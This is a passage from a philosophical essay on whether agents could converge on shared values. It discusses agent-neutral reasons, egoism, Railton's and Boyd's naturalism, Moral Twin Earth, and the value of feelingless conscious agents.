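Suppose Rawlette is right that anyone who burns a hand can tell from the feeling alone that it is bad. Two people who have learned this may still want opposite things. Oona and Piet have each broken an ankle on the same mountain, and they have one dose of morphine, too little to help either of them much if they split it. Both are egoists, who care in the end only about their own happiness. They agree about how badly each ankle hurts and how long the pain will last. They also agree that Oona has a reason to take the morphine and that Piet has one too. But each wants the morphine for themselves, and no further fact about how pain feels will change that.

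Oona and Piet share the principle that everyone has a reason to stop their own pain. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, because a general statement of it has to refer back to whoever has the reason, as "their own" does here. An agent-neutral reason needs no such reference. If pain gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so, then Piet's ankle gives Oona a reason as well as Piet. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011) distinguishes three main ways of drawing this line, which don't always agree.)

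Agent-relative reasons can be objective. It could be true, regardless of what anyone thinks, that each agent should look after itself, and every species in the galaxy might discover this. But they would then share values only in the way that parents at a school race do, when each hopes their own child will win. For their values to converge, pain would have to give agent-neutral reasons, and agents would have to be able to discover that it does.

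### Pain seen from outside

Thomas Nagel thinks that pain gives agent-neutral reasons. People can picture the world with themselves as just one person among many. Nagel asks us to look at pain in this way and try to deny that a man has any reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. Hardly anyone can deny it, but that leaves open whether anyone besides the man has a reason to care about his pain.

Nagel argues that if your pain gave a reason only to you, you would have to believe that you have a reason to take an aspirin for your headache, but that there is no reason for you to have the aspirin. He finds this very peculiar. He also imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how the pain of the patient groaning in the next bed could give him a reason to want anything. Nagel thinks only a philosopher would ask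 this, because the obvious answer is that the other patient's pain is just as awful.

Oona can agree that Piet's pain is just as awful as hers. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that equal awfulness makes pain agent-neutrally bad only if the awfulness is itself agent-neutral, and Piet's pain may just be as awful for Piet as Oona's is for Oona. She can also accept the remark about the aspirin. It sounds peculiar mostly because "there is no reason for you to have one" suggests that nobody has a reason, and she thinks the person with the headache does.

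Nagel's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) partly answers Carlson's objection. Someone in pain wants the pain to stop, without thinking about the total amount of pain in the world or about the pain being his own. Even a creature with no idea of itself as distinct from others could be aware of how bad its pain was. Nagel concludes that when we consider the pain from outside, we should adopt the sufferer's attitude without adding a reference to the sufferer, and so judge that "this experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

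This describes pain well, but a thought can depend on who has it without mentioning that person. A child who looks out of the window and says "it's raining" needn't be thinking about her town, and may never have heard of any other. Her remark is still about the weather there, and nobody should take it as a claim about the weather everywhere. Similarly, a baby's wish for its pain to stop may be only about its own pain. The baby doesn't need to think of the pain as its own, because it has never felt anyone else's.

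Nagel thinks that once we admit that agent-neutral reasons are possible, the badness of burns is such a natural example that anyone who denies it has to say why, though he doesn't claim to have a proof. His evidence is that people with burns badly want the pain to stop, and that nobody had to train them to want this. But we would expect the same if pain gave reasons only to the person who feels it. The argument will mainly persuade readers who already find that the other patient's pain matters when they think about the hospital, which includes most of us but not Oona.

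Even if Nagel is right, agents who agreed about pain could still want many different things. He accepts that people also have agent-relative reasons, which come from their own projects and attachments. For example, he can't see the point of running twenty-six miles without stopping, and he doesn't think a correct objective view must endorse the runner's reasons.

### The premise that Sidgwick's egoist rejects

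Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, worked out what an egoist would have to grant before anyone could argue him into caring about others for their own sake. In outline, the argument is:

1. My happiness is good, and not only for me but from the point of view of the universe.
2. From that point of view, my happiness is no more important than anyone else's equal happiness.
3. So everyone's happiness is good in the same way, and a reasonable agent should aim at it.

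Sidgwick thinks that an egoist who says nature designed him to seek his own happiness has already accepted the first claim, and that the rest follows. A more careful egoist says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. He doesn't say that it is good from the point of view of the universe, so he doesn't have to explain why other people's happiness isn't. He can accept the second claim as a statement about what would be true if happiness had that kind of value, without denying anything about how pain feels.

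Sidgwick saw no way to refute the egoist, who ultimately aims only at his own happiness. In the final chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and says he doesn't see how to prove that it isn't fundamental in deciding what a person should ultimately aim at. We can still try to show the egoist that helping others will make him happier. If we succeed, he will have a new means to his own happiness, but his final values won't change.

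The egoist does lose something by rejecting the first claim. Oona can say that her pain matters to her, but not that it simply matters. If Piet takes the morphine while she is asleep, she can't complain that he ignored a reason to leave it for her, because on her view her pain gave him none. She can only threaten him or offer him something in return. Most people in agony feel that anyone nearby has at least some reason to help, and Oona has to regard this feeling as a mistake even when she has it herself.

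Moore thought that egoism was also inconsistent. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he argued that a pleasure can belong to me but that its goodness can't. When I speak of "my own good", I can mean only that my having something is good absolutely, so everyone has as much reason as I do to want me to have it. An egoist who applies his theory to everyone therefore claims that each person's happiness is the only good thing, which is a contradiction.

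But the rule that everyone should be home by dark requires each villager to be in their own house. It doesn't imply that each house is the only place where anyone should be. Likewise, "everyone should pursue their own happiness" gives each person a different end without contradiction. Later in *Hedonism*, Moore complains that Sidgwick never defined what it means for the difference between two people's happiness to be "for him all-important". The notion of an agent-relative reason defines this clearly enough.

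Sidgwick had a better challenge. If the egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, we may ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Hume thought that a self is only a series of feelings. If that is right, it isn't obvious why Oona should save half her chocolate for her future self when she won't share it with Piet. The egoist who accepted Parfit's view of identity had the same problem. Oona can reply that there is more to a self than Hume thought. She can also stop saving for later and eat all the chocolate now, which would be consistent but would still give Piet nothing.

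Sidgwick found it self-evident that other people's happiness is as worthy of pursuit as one's own, but he also thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. He concluded that morality would be completely rational only if someone could show that pursuing other people's happiness never really conflicts with pursuing one's own. Someone who agreed with him would admit that Piet's pain gave her a reason to hand over the morphine, but would still think it irrational to do so unless it made her happier in the end.

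### Sinhababu's universality argument

An agent-neutral standard might apply to feelings even if none applies to actions. Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, doesn't think that nature contains reasons for action that hold for everyone, since creatures with different desires have reasons to do different things. But he thinks there is a way that everyone should feel, much as everyone who looks at a triangle should see a triangle. His argument has three premises:

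1. Something is good if and only if it should please all possible moral perceivers.
2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
3. Something makes the pleasure of all possible moral perceivers accurate if and only if it is pleasure.

It follows that all pleasure is good and nothing else is. Sinhababu uses "moral perceiver" to mean any being that has pleasant and unpleasant feelings and takes them to be about something objective. He includes aliens and hobbits because he wants a standard for every possible being of this kind.

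Sinhababu believes that feelings about things, such as hope and horror, represent the world as sights and sounds do, so they can be accurate or inaccurate. He judges their accuracy by likeness, just as a portrait is accurate to the extent that it looks like the sitter. When you empathise with a friend, your feeling is accurate if she feels the same way. Sinhababu applies this test to moral feelings too. Hope feels pleasant, so it is accurate when you hope for someone's pleasure and inaccurate when you hope for a famine. Horror feels unpleasant, so it accurately represents suffering.

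The first premise defines "good" but leaves open whether anything is good. Sinhababu wants this because someone who praises famine is then wrong but not confused about the word. Sidgwick's egoist can also accept the definition and say that nothing should please everyone.

Sinhababu describes a case in which egoists and altruists should hope for the same thing. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth in front of it. You are one of the six, but you don't know which. Your chance of dying is 1/6 if someone pushes and 5/6 if nobody does, so you should hope for the push whether you care only about yourself or about everyone. But the egoists agree with each other only because they don't know which of the six they are. Learning this reduces their agreement, because the one who would be pushed then hopes that nobody pushes, while the other five still hope for the push.

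Sinhababu defends the second premise with experiments in which unpleasant smells, or questionnaires that were hard to read, led people to judge actions more harshly. He takes this as evidence that displeasure produces beliefs about wrongness in the way that dark visual experiences produce beliefs about dark objects. Later studies have found that disgust has little or no effect on moral judgment. Even a large effect wouldn't show that feelings represent what they lead us to believe, since a headache can make you think badly of your colleagues without representing anything about them.

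The third premise is harder to defend, because many things represent the world accurately without resembling it. A fuel gauge, for example, can accurately show how much petrol is in a tank without resembling petrol. Sinhababu accepts this about colour. If we see lemons as yellow and some aliens see them as purple, both experiences may be accurate, as long as each represents whatever regularly causes it. He doesn't accept the same for moral feelings, because different things please different creatures, and their pleasure would then be accurate about different things. He rejects cultural standards for the same reason. He also rejects a rule on which each pleasure accurately represents only itself, because it leads to a form of egoism.

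Oona would object to that last step. The rejected rule applies to everyone in the same way, just as "be home by dark" applies to every villager. It fails Sinhababu's test only because he requires everyone's pleasure to be accurate about the same thing, and an egoist has never accepted that requirement. Sinhababu can reply that a standard must meet it to count as *moral*. He may well be right, but Oona can then concede that the rule isn't moral and go on as before.

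Street's Caligula delights in other people's pain. According to the argument, his feeling is about as inaccurate as a feeling can be, because it is pleasant and their pain is unpleasant. But a photographic negative can represent a scene accurately even though it shows light as dark and dark as light. If pleasure represented the world in that way, everyone's pleasure would be accurate about pain, and all possible moral perceivers should enjoy suffering. This reversal rule gives them all the same object, just as the likeness rule does. Sinhababu could answer that likeness is a simpler relation than reversal, and he does appeal to simplicity. Simplicity might help us choose between the two rules if we already knew that feelings follow one of them, but it is little reason to think that they do.

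Caligula could also deny that his delight represents anything. He needs to know how his victims feel to enjoy their suffering, so his empathy may be excellent, and his delight may be a response to what he learns through it. If he thinks of cruelty as a private taste, like a taste for liquorice, he doesn't take his pleasure to be about anything objective. He is then arguably not a moral perceiver, and the argument doesn't show that he has made a mistake.

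If the argument did work, it would establish far more than that we should all be horrified by torture. Sinhababu imagines botanists who engineer plants that feel intense pleasure, and astronauts who cover lifeless planets with them. He thinks every possible moral perceiver should hope for this, but he doesn't think believing so would be enough to make anyone help.

### What a reasoner without feelings could learn

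Frank Jackson imagined a neuroscientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world on a black-and-white screen. She knows every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something.

Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains when she first sees red. She may learn a new fact that all her physics had left out. She may gain only abilities, such as being able to imagine red. Or she may become acquainted with red, as you become acquainted with a city by going there, even if you had already read every truth about it.

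Kahane (2010) adapts the story to pain in *Feeling pain for the very first time*. He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new *normative* knowledge, or knowledge of what is good or bad or what there is reason to do. A hypothetical person, Nell, knows all the physics and biology of pain but has never had a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. What is she missing, and does she need it to grasp that pain is bad?

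If Rawlette is right, Nell lacks the concept of badness. Sinhababu similarly thinks that without feelings like hope and guilt, goodness would be as hard for us to understand as yellow is for someone who has never seen it. But people blind from birth know a lot about yellow, including that lemons are yellow and that yellow is more like orange than like blue. They learn this from people who can see, and they can check some of what they hear, for instance by asking which bananas are yellow and then tasting them. Nell could learn the sentence "pain is bad" from us in the same way. But, like the unfeeling scientists imagined earlier, she would find that it added nothing to her predictions, so she couldn't check it the way blind people check claims about yellow.

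Nell's position is better if she lacks only acquaintance, because then she isn't missing any truth about pain. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, applies this idea to people who do have feelings. Even if you have had a toothache exactly like your neighbour's and know that hers is bad, you have never felt *hers*. In this respect, everyone is like Mary before she left the room. Atiq thinks this kind of ignorance explains what is wrong with people who are indifferent to the suffering of others. Street has called an exact account of their mistake the "Holy Grail" of secular metaethics.

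Atiq argues that anyone who felt your pain, along with your aversion to it, would necessarily be averse to it too. Nothing in how an aversion feels marks it as belonging to one person, so whoever felt it would feel it as their own. He mentions the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are linked by a band of tissue. In one reported incident, Krista said her sister had a headache, and then both howled at the same moment.

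If someone connected Oona's brain to Piet's ankle, she would want his pain to stop, but only because she now felt it, and she would be just as happy to pull out the wire. Atiq anticipates this and replies that she would have to relieve Piet's pain if she wanted to go on knowing what his experience was like, and that people who help when they could turn away from their own distress show a kind of intellectual courage. This gives Oona a reason to help only if she values that knowledge, and she has shown no sign that she does. The argument doesn't apply to Nell, because she can't feel anyone's pain.

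Whether Nell can find the badness of pain by observation also depends on what makes pain bad. If pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it, she can probably find out where the badness occurs, because dislike affects what people do. If pain is bad because of how it feels, she can find the badness only indirectly. The patients with asymbolia may not show that dislike makes pain bad. *Pain, dislike and experience* (Kahane, 2009) argues that even if pain isn't bad when nobody dislikes it, ordinary pain may still be bad because of how it feels. So Nell could find that pain is bad only when someone dislikes it and still not know whether the dislike makes it bad.

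Nell would also need a reason to think that what creatures dislike is bad at all. Nagel's view may help her most. He says that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can look at the world objectively has a reason to want it to stop, and that we find such reasons by starting from how things appear to particular people. Nell can learn that pain appears bad to everyone who has it. But to get us to accept that it is bad for everyone, Nagel tells us to concentrate on what pain is like, which she can't do.

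If grasping that pain is bad requires having felt something, agents could converge on its badness only if they can feel. Nell might still understand what it is for things to go badly if she has her own aims and knows what it is to fail at them. Rawlette would disagree, because she thinks wanting things isn't enough for that understanding.

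## Interests and needs as natural facts about value

Nell has never felt anything, but she can find out that a child without vitamin C will develop scurvy and that a feverish dog needs water. Some naturalists think facts like these are already facts about value, because they are about what is good for the child or the dog. Nell can learn them as she learns the rest of biology.

Railton developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Moral Realism* (1986). He defines a person's good as what that person would want if they knew enough, and then defines moral rightness in terms of the good of everyone affected. He wants to show that value, defined this way, can help explain what people do and how their desires change. He doesn't claim to prove his theory to a sceptic.

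### What Lonnie needs

Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick and craves milk because it is familiar. But he is also dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice. The milk he wants isn't good for him, because it would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon help.

Railton imagines a second version of Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. He would want himself to want clear fluids. The question is about Lonnie's place because the two can need different things. Lonnie may badly need a guidebook, for example, while Lonnie-Plus already knows what is in it. Something is good for Lonnie, in a non-moral sense, if it would satisfy an interest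 of this kind.

Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, his digestion and his tastes, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus wants them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give a particular event a probability of one fifth, but it has that probability because of the laws of physics and the state of the uranium, whatever the physicist thinks.

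The definition gives a clear answer only if every version of Lonnie who learns everything ends up wanting the same thing for the original Lonnie. Railton admits that this may depend on whether the order of learning matters, which he calls a big "if". This makes the theory more secure for needs than for ideals. The order hardly matters for thirst, since Lonnie-Plus will recommend water whatever he learns first. It could matter a lot for someone deciding whether to be an altruist, as Carlsmith's example of the corrupting novel suggests.

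### Learning from what goes wrong

Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. The natural explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better than Lonnie's did. Their beliefs about their interests don't explain the difference, because Lonnie would have felt just as ill even if he had been certain that milk was good for him.

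Lonnie can learn from this without understanding it. In Railton's story he drinks the milk and feels worse, then drinks some 7-Up, feels better within a few hours, and buys more. After several trips like this one, he wants clear drinks rather than milk when he is ill, though he may never have heard of dehydration. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. He argues that something like it must exist, because creatures whose wants never adjusted to their needs wouldn't have survived long. But he thinks it is unreliable, because people can live their whole lives without noticing some of their most basic interests, and a culture can teach them to want things that harm them.

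This mechanism changes what Lonnie wants as well as what he believes, which Bayes's theorem couldn't do for Ines and Karl. But he may only have learned a better means to feeling well, which he wanted all along. Another of Railton's examples is closer to a change in final values. An undergraduate who thought he was cut out for mathematics takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better.

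Suppose a classmate started with the same plan but had a different talent, and the same two courses left her more devoted to mathematics. Both students have learned something true about what is good for them, and their values have diverged. Railton's theory allows for this. It predicts the most agreement where people are most alike and trial and error works well, which means wide agreement about water and sleep and much less about careers.

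### Counting everyone's interests

So far Railton has described only what is good for one person. He thinks moral judgments concern cases where several people's interests are at stake, and take an impartial point of view. He therefore proposes that the right thing to do is whatever would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone had full and vivid information. This requires comparing different people's interests, which we do by asking whether it would matter more to us to get X if we were Ann or to get Y if we were Ben. Railton has to assume that fully informed people would give much the same answer, and he acknowledges that this is a strong assumption.

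Railton uses a collapsed roof to show how a fact about what ought to happen could explain something that does happen. We might say that the roof fell in under snow because the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights and were only two-by-sixes. "Ought" here refers to what a roof needs to carry that much snow. Similarly, he suggests, a society that ignores one group's interests is liable to unrest. Morale may fall and authority weaken even while everyone, including the neglected group, believes the society is just. The discontent may then lead people to think it unjust and press for change. Railton's examples include revolts against the feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

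He finds some support for this in history. Moral concern has spread, with many reversals, from the tribe towards the whole species. Rules against theft and aggression benefit nearly everyone, and they became settled earlier than rules against slavery or caste. But he doesn't think progress is inevitable. He points out that plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

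Another difficulty is that unrest depends on power. Suppose a mill's working hours benefit its owner by 50 units and harm each of 100 workers by 1 unit. The total is 50 − 100 = −50, so the hours are wrong by Railton's standard, and the workers may strike until the owner shortens them. Now suppose the mill's smoke benefits the owner by the same amount and does the same harm to each of 100 infants. The total is again −50, but infants can't strike. Railton recognises that children and future generations are a special case, and says they gain protection when other people come to include them among their own interests. That surely happens, but it depends on what those other people care about.

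Unrest is therefore good evidence that someone's interests are being harmed, but it isn't evidence that everyone's interests should count equally. Someone who thinks that "right" means whatever arrangement the stronger groups will put up with could explain the same strikes and revolts. Railton concedes that his historical explanations are too general to separate his theory from close rivals, such as one on which the distribution of benefits matters as well as their size. Two historians could therefore agree about every revolt and still disagree about which of these standards is the moral one.

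### The burning cat and the proton

Railton was partly answering a challenge from Gilbert Harman. In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman imagines that you come round a corner, see some children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and see at once that this is wrong. He compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." You both judge without conscious reasoning, and you both rely on things you already believe. But the best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. Harman says that to explain your thought we need only what the children did and your moral upbringing, and that whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation.

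Williams thought that facts explain agreement in science but not in ethics. Harman's challenge is more basic because it applies to a single observer's judgment. Comparing ethics to mathematics doesn't easily answer it. Neither numbers nor wrongness can affect our eyes, but physicists need numbers to explain what they observe, and Harman thinks nobody needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

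Harman still allowed that moral facts might be complicated natural facts. We accept facts about the average American, though they explain no observation of any particular American, because we can define them exactly in terms of facts about Americans. We can't define colours so exactly, but we accept facts about colour because we keep using them in explanations, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. It seemed to Harman that we can neither define moral facts exactly nor use them in explanations this way. He could see how a good watch might be one that serves our interest in knowing the time, but not how to extend this account to cases where people's interests conflict.

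Harman gives the example of a doctor with five dying patients, each of whom needs a different organ, and a healthy patient who has come in for tests. The doctor could save the five by cutting up the healthy patient. Almost everyone thinks the doctor mustn't do it, and Harman asks which fact about interests could make that true.

Railton supplies a definition of the kind that Harman found missing, but it has trouble with Room 306. If everyone's interests count equally, five lives appear to outweigh one. Railton could answer that people would avoid hospitals that killed one patient to save five, which would change the total. Even so, the healthy patient would be safe because other people feared hospitals, which isn't why most of us think the doctor should leave him alone. Railton says that his definitions are meant to reform our moral concepts and needn't fit every intuition. Harman had warned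 that someone who redefines "ought" in this way may slip back into the old meaning, for instance by showing that a law fails the new standard and then expecting everybody to oppose it.

### Hitler's depravity

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in "Moral Explanations" (1984) that moral facts explain things all the time. For example, Hitler ordered the extermination of millions of people partly because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon's test, reproduced in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been true even if the assumption had been false. Hitler's depravity passes the test, because if he hadn't been depraved he wouldn't have given the orders.

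According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Sturgeon thought that moral facts explain people's moral judgments as well as their actions. For example, you might see children setting a cat on fire and think "that's wrong". If they hadn't been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, and you wouldn't have thought that.

A critic will say that this takes for granted which acts are wrong, and Sturgeon does assume, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts. But a physicist also relies on background theory when he sees a trail and infers that a proton made it. If we may use background theory in physics, it seems unfair to forbid it in ethics.

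However, people with the opposite morality can use the test too. A community that admires cruelty could call Hitler's character "splendid" and say that he wouldn't have given the orders without it, so his splendour passes the test as easily as his depravity does. Both sides agree that his hatred and ruthlessness led to the killings, and each has a bridge principle that links those traits to a value. Sturgeon has a good answer to the claim that moral facts could never explain anything, but the test doesn't help the two sides work out which principle is true.

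The philosopher Neil Sinclair argues that even expressivists can say that Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was depraved. If Sinclair is right, such explanations don't favour realists over expressivists.

### Boyd's cluster of goods

Richard Boyd developed a related theory in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, calls the paper the classic manifesto of Cornell realism, the school of naturalism to which Sturgeon also belonged. Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health, play, cooperation and some control over one's own life, rather than a single natural property. These things tend to support each other. People with friends are more likely to stay healthy, for example, and healthy people find it easier to help their friends. The cluster also includes whatever holds the other goods together,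 such as mutual respect. Boyd calls such a cluster "homeostatic", after the processes that keep the body's temperature steady.

By studying tigers, zoologists learned that they usually have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, but that a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Boyd thinks we learn what goodness is in much the same way, by finding out which social arrangements meet people's needs and which of those needs support each other.

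Boyd also explains how the word "good" comes to refer to the cluster. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word more nearly true of that property. Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Likewise, people who defended slavery or the divine right of kings were talking about goodness and getting it wrong. Boyd attributes much of their error to distorting influences such as self-interest, and expects moral beliefs to converge as those influences weaken and people learn more.

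The cluster of human needs depends on what humans are like. Suppose that intelligent octopuses live alone, never meet their parents and get sick in company. Friendship would not benefit them, and the things that are good for them would support each other in different ways. Humans and octopuses could each learn what the other needs without coming to want the other's kind of life. Basing value on a cluster of needs is also open to dispute, since some people base it on something else, such as complexity.

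### Agreement about what is good for whom

A cuckoo chick hatches in a reed warbler's nest and pushes the warbler's eggs over the side. Nell can work out that the nest is good for the cuckoo and that the cuckoo is bad for the warblers, and any other careful observer would reach the same conclusion. These facts don't settle whether she should remove the cuckoo. To decide, she would need to care about one of the birds or have a principle for weighing their interests against each other.

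Railton accepts something similar for human beings. People differ in their make-up and circumstances, so they needn't have the same basic interests. He even allows that some people may need rather unpleasant things to flourish. A fully informed Caligula might want the actual Caligula to go on torturing people. Railton would then say that the torture was good for Caligula but morally wrong, because its victims' interests count as much as his.

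Caligula needn't care that it is wrong. Railton discusses a milder character, Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks promises and steals whenever it benefits him. The knave knows that justice is real, can tell just people from those who only seem just, and uses this knowledge in his schemes. He can admit that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks the knave may be perfectly rational. On Railton's view, a rational agent has reason to pursue its own ends, which need not include justice.

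Railton says the knave still ought to be just, because moral standards apply to people whether or not they have a reason to comply. He compares these standards to those of logic. A man may have mixed up two old acquaintances and so hold contradictory beliefs about them. Logically, he ought not to hold both beliefs, but he has no more reason to look for the mistake than to leave his New Jersey home to hunt alligators in a Georgia swamp in case he is one day stranded there.

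Railton calls the resulting values "objective without being cosmic". They depend on facts about people and their surroundings that anyone can discover. But the theory predicts shared final values only where agents are built alike, or where some have come to care about the others. Railton suggests changing how we live so that acting morally more often serves the ends people will actually have. He doesn't try to show that morality is rational for everyone whatever their ends. If a city made honesty more profitable than theft, the knave would become honest without valuing honesty for its own sake.

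### What the twins are talking about

Horgan and Timmons directed their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment at Boyd's theory in particular. On Moral Twin Earth, a different natural property regulates the use of moral words. In Väyrynen's more detailed version, from *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people on Earth apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness overall, while their twins apply it to whatever they could will as a universal law, which is Kant's test.

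If a surgeon from each planet came to Room 306, the Earth surgeon would say that cutting up the healthy patient would be good, and the twin would say that it wouldn't. Boyd's theory seems to imply that both may be right, though they appear to disagree. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, conclude that realists who treat moral words like the names of natural kinds end up as relativists. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, thinks the example threatens naturalist realism in general, because moral facts could then differ between two worlds that are alike in all the relevant natural facts. He defends naturalism along Aristotelian lines. Aristotelians traditionally judge a living thing by the standards of its own kind, which again gives humans and octopuses different goods.

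Some naturalists deny that the surgeons clearly disagree about a single property. Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the story leaves out too much and loses its force once someone fills in the gaps. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the usual intuition against one of the critics who think it unreliable.

Väyrynen asks what would happen if both populations kept reasoning about what is good. If they eventually agreed, and not by luck or bias, then they were probably talking about the same thing, as Boyd's theory implies. But they might never agree, even without bias. On Boyd's theory, people refer to goodness only if they can learn about it. If one population can do this and the other can't, they must differ in how they use the word, in the beliefs they began with or in how well they reason. Väyrynen argues that once we add any of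 these differences to the story, it is no longer clear that both populations mean the same thing by "good".

This may well save Boyd's account of reference. But it leaves open whether the twins and the people of Earth would come to agree, and value convergence depends on that.

Other naturalists hold that some properties attract reference, so that a word can refer to one of them even when people often misapply the word. David Lewis thought that our words tend to refer to properties that mark real divisions in the world. That would explain why "green" means green, and not "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards", although both meanings fit how we have used the word so far. Mark van Roojen applied this idea to ethics. If one property attracts the word "good" strongly enough, both surgeons refer to it and at least one is mistaken.

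We then need to know what makes a property attractive. Divisions that are useful in physics, such as that between positive and negative charge, have no obvious bearing on how to live. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Good on Twin Earth*, says that moral words refer to normatively significant kinds, and that we find these through moral theory rather than leaving them to scientists. That fits how people argue about ethics. But the surgeons disagree about moral theory, so each will think a different property is the significant one.

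Merli also suggests a compromise, in which naturalism is true of moral judgments but expressivism is true of the last "ought" before someone acts. The surgeons could then agree that operating would be good in the Earth sense but not in the twins' sense. They would still be in conflict, because one would be trying to operate and the other trying to stop him.

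## Which feature of the world grounds value, and what could decide it

A complete record of the natural world would include the charge of every particle and how much every toothache hurts, but no entry would be labeled "source of value". If some natural feature does ground value, an agent with this record would still need a reason to pick that feature over countless others. Rawlette would pick pleasure, because she thinks goodness is part of how pleasure feels. But some people who feel the same pleasures would pick a different feature.

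### Four trustees and an island

A shipowner leaves a small, empty island to four trustees, with enough money for one project. They agree on every prediction about the island, but their final values differ. Vera cares about valence, Priya about whether preferences are satisfied, Liam about living systems and Cosima about complexity.

The trustees consider four plans. They could open a sanctuary for old donkeys. They could look after the island's graveyard. Thousands of people abroad badly want this, but they will never find out whether it was done. The trustees could let the bog and heath spread. Or they could install a solar-powered machine that calculates increasingly intricate patterns that nobody will look at. Together they score what each plan would produce out of ten.

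| Plan | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Living systems | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey sanctuary | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Graveyard | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Bog and heath | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Pattern machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Vera votes for the donkeys, Priya for the graveyard, Liam for the bog and Cosima for the machine. None of them has made a factual mistake, and each could have predicted the other three votes. If a new survey of the island changed the scores, all four would accept the changes and could still vote four different ways. They would agree to put out a fire that threatened the whole island, because the fire would be bad by every column. Agents often agree in ordinary cases like this one because the features they value tend to go together.

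Perhaps all four features matter, but then we need to know how much weight to give each one. If we simply add up each row, the bog comes first with 17 and the donkeys second with 16. If pleasure counts double, the donkeys lead by 25 to 19. Nobody has explained why a 9 for pleasure should count the same as a 9 for complexity, and the record of natural facts doesn't contain the weights.

### Consciousness without pleasure

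Vera thinks conscious experience matters only when it feels good or bad. David Chalmers tests this view with "Vulcans", who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. If only good and bad feelings matter, then other things being equal, it is permissible to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. Chalmers finds this monstrous, and most people would probably agree.

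One explanation, from Niikawa's *Consciousness Is Sublime* (2025), is that consciousness is sublime in the way that a wilderness of volcanoes and glaciers is, so killing a Vulcan destroys something sublime. His evidence is the awe he feels when he considers how mysterious it is that consciousness exists in a physical world, how it allows a life to go well or badly, and how complex yet orderly it is. He says this awe gives him some reason to believe that consciousness is sublime, just as fear of a wasp gives you some reason to believe that it is dangerous, unless you learn something that undermines the feeling.

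Niikawa considers awe a pleasant emotion on balance, and Vulcans have no pleasant emotions, so they couldn't discover the value of their own consciousness the way he discovered the value of his. He allows that people can justify beliefs about value in other ways, such as by pure reasoning, but he doesn't offer such an argument here.

Most people don't feel awe at consciousness. Niikawa answers that they haven't attended to it with enough understanding, or with the attitude they would bring to a work of art. He accepts that it would count against his view if competent people did all this and still felt nothing, but he thinks sceptics have to find such people. That is fair in principle, but whenever sceptics find someone who feels nothing, a defender can suspect that the person had the wrong attitude.

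Sublimity may also be too weak to explain the original reaction. If engineers blow up a magnificent cliff to build a road to a hospital, we may regret it, but killing a Vulcan who was standing in the way would be much worse.

### Autonomy without feeling

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, thinks the Vulcans are protected by their autonomy, the capacity to govern themselves by reasoning about what to do. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on her options, judges them well and acts on her judgments, but she has no feelings. Mogensen argues that nothing can be good or bad for her, because what is good for someone must stir some feeling in them. He still thinks it would be wrong to kill agents like her to give a hamster a huckleberry.

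His argument starts from what people owe one another. If you secretly add meat to your vegan housemate's lentil stew because you think she needs the protein, you wrong her even if the meat does her good. We have a reason to respect her choice apart from concern for her welfare, so we could owe the same respect to an agent who has no welfare. Killing people also seems about equally wrong whether they are young or old, happy or depressed, though some of them would lose far more happiness by dying than others.

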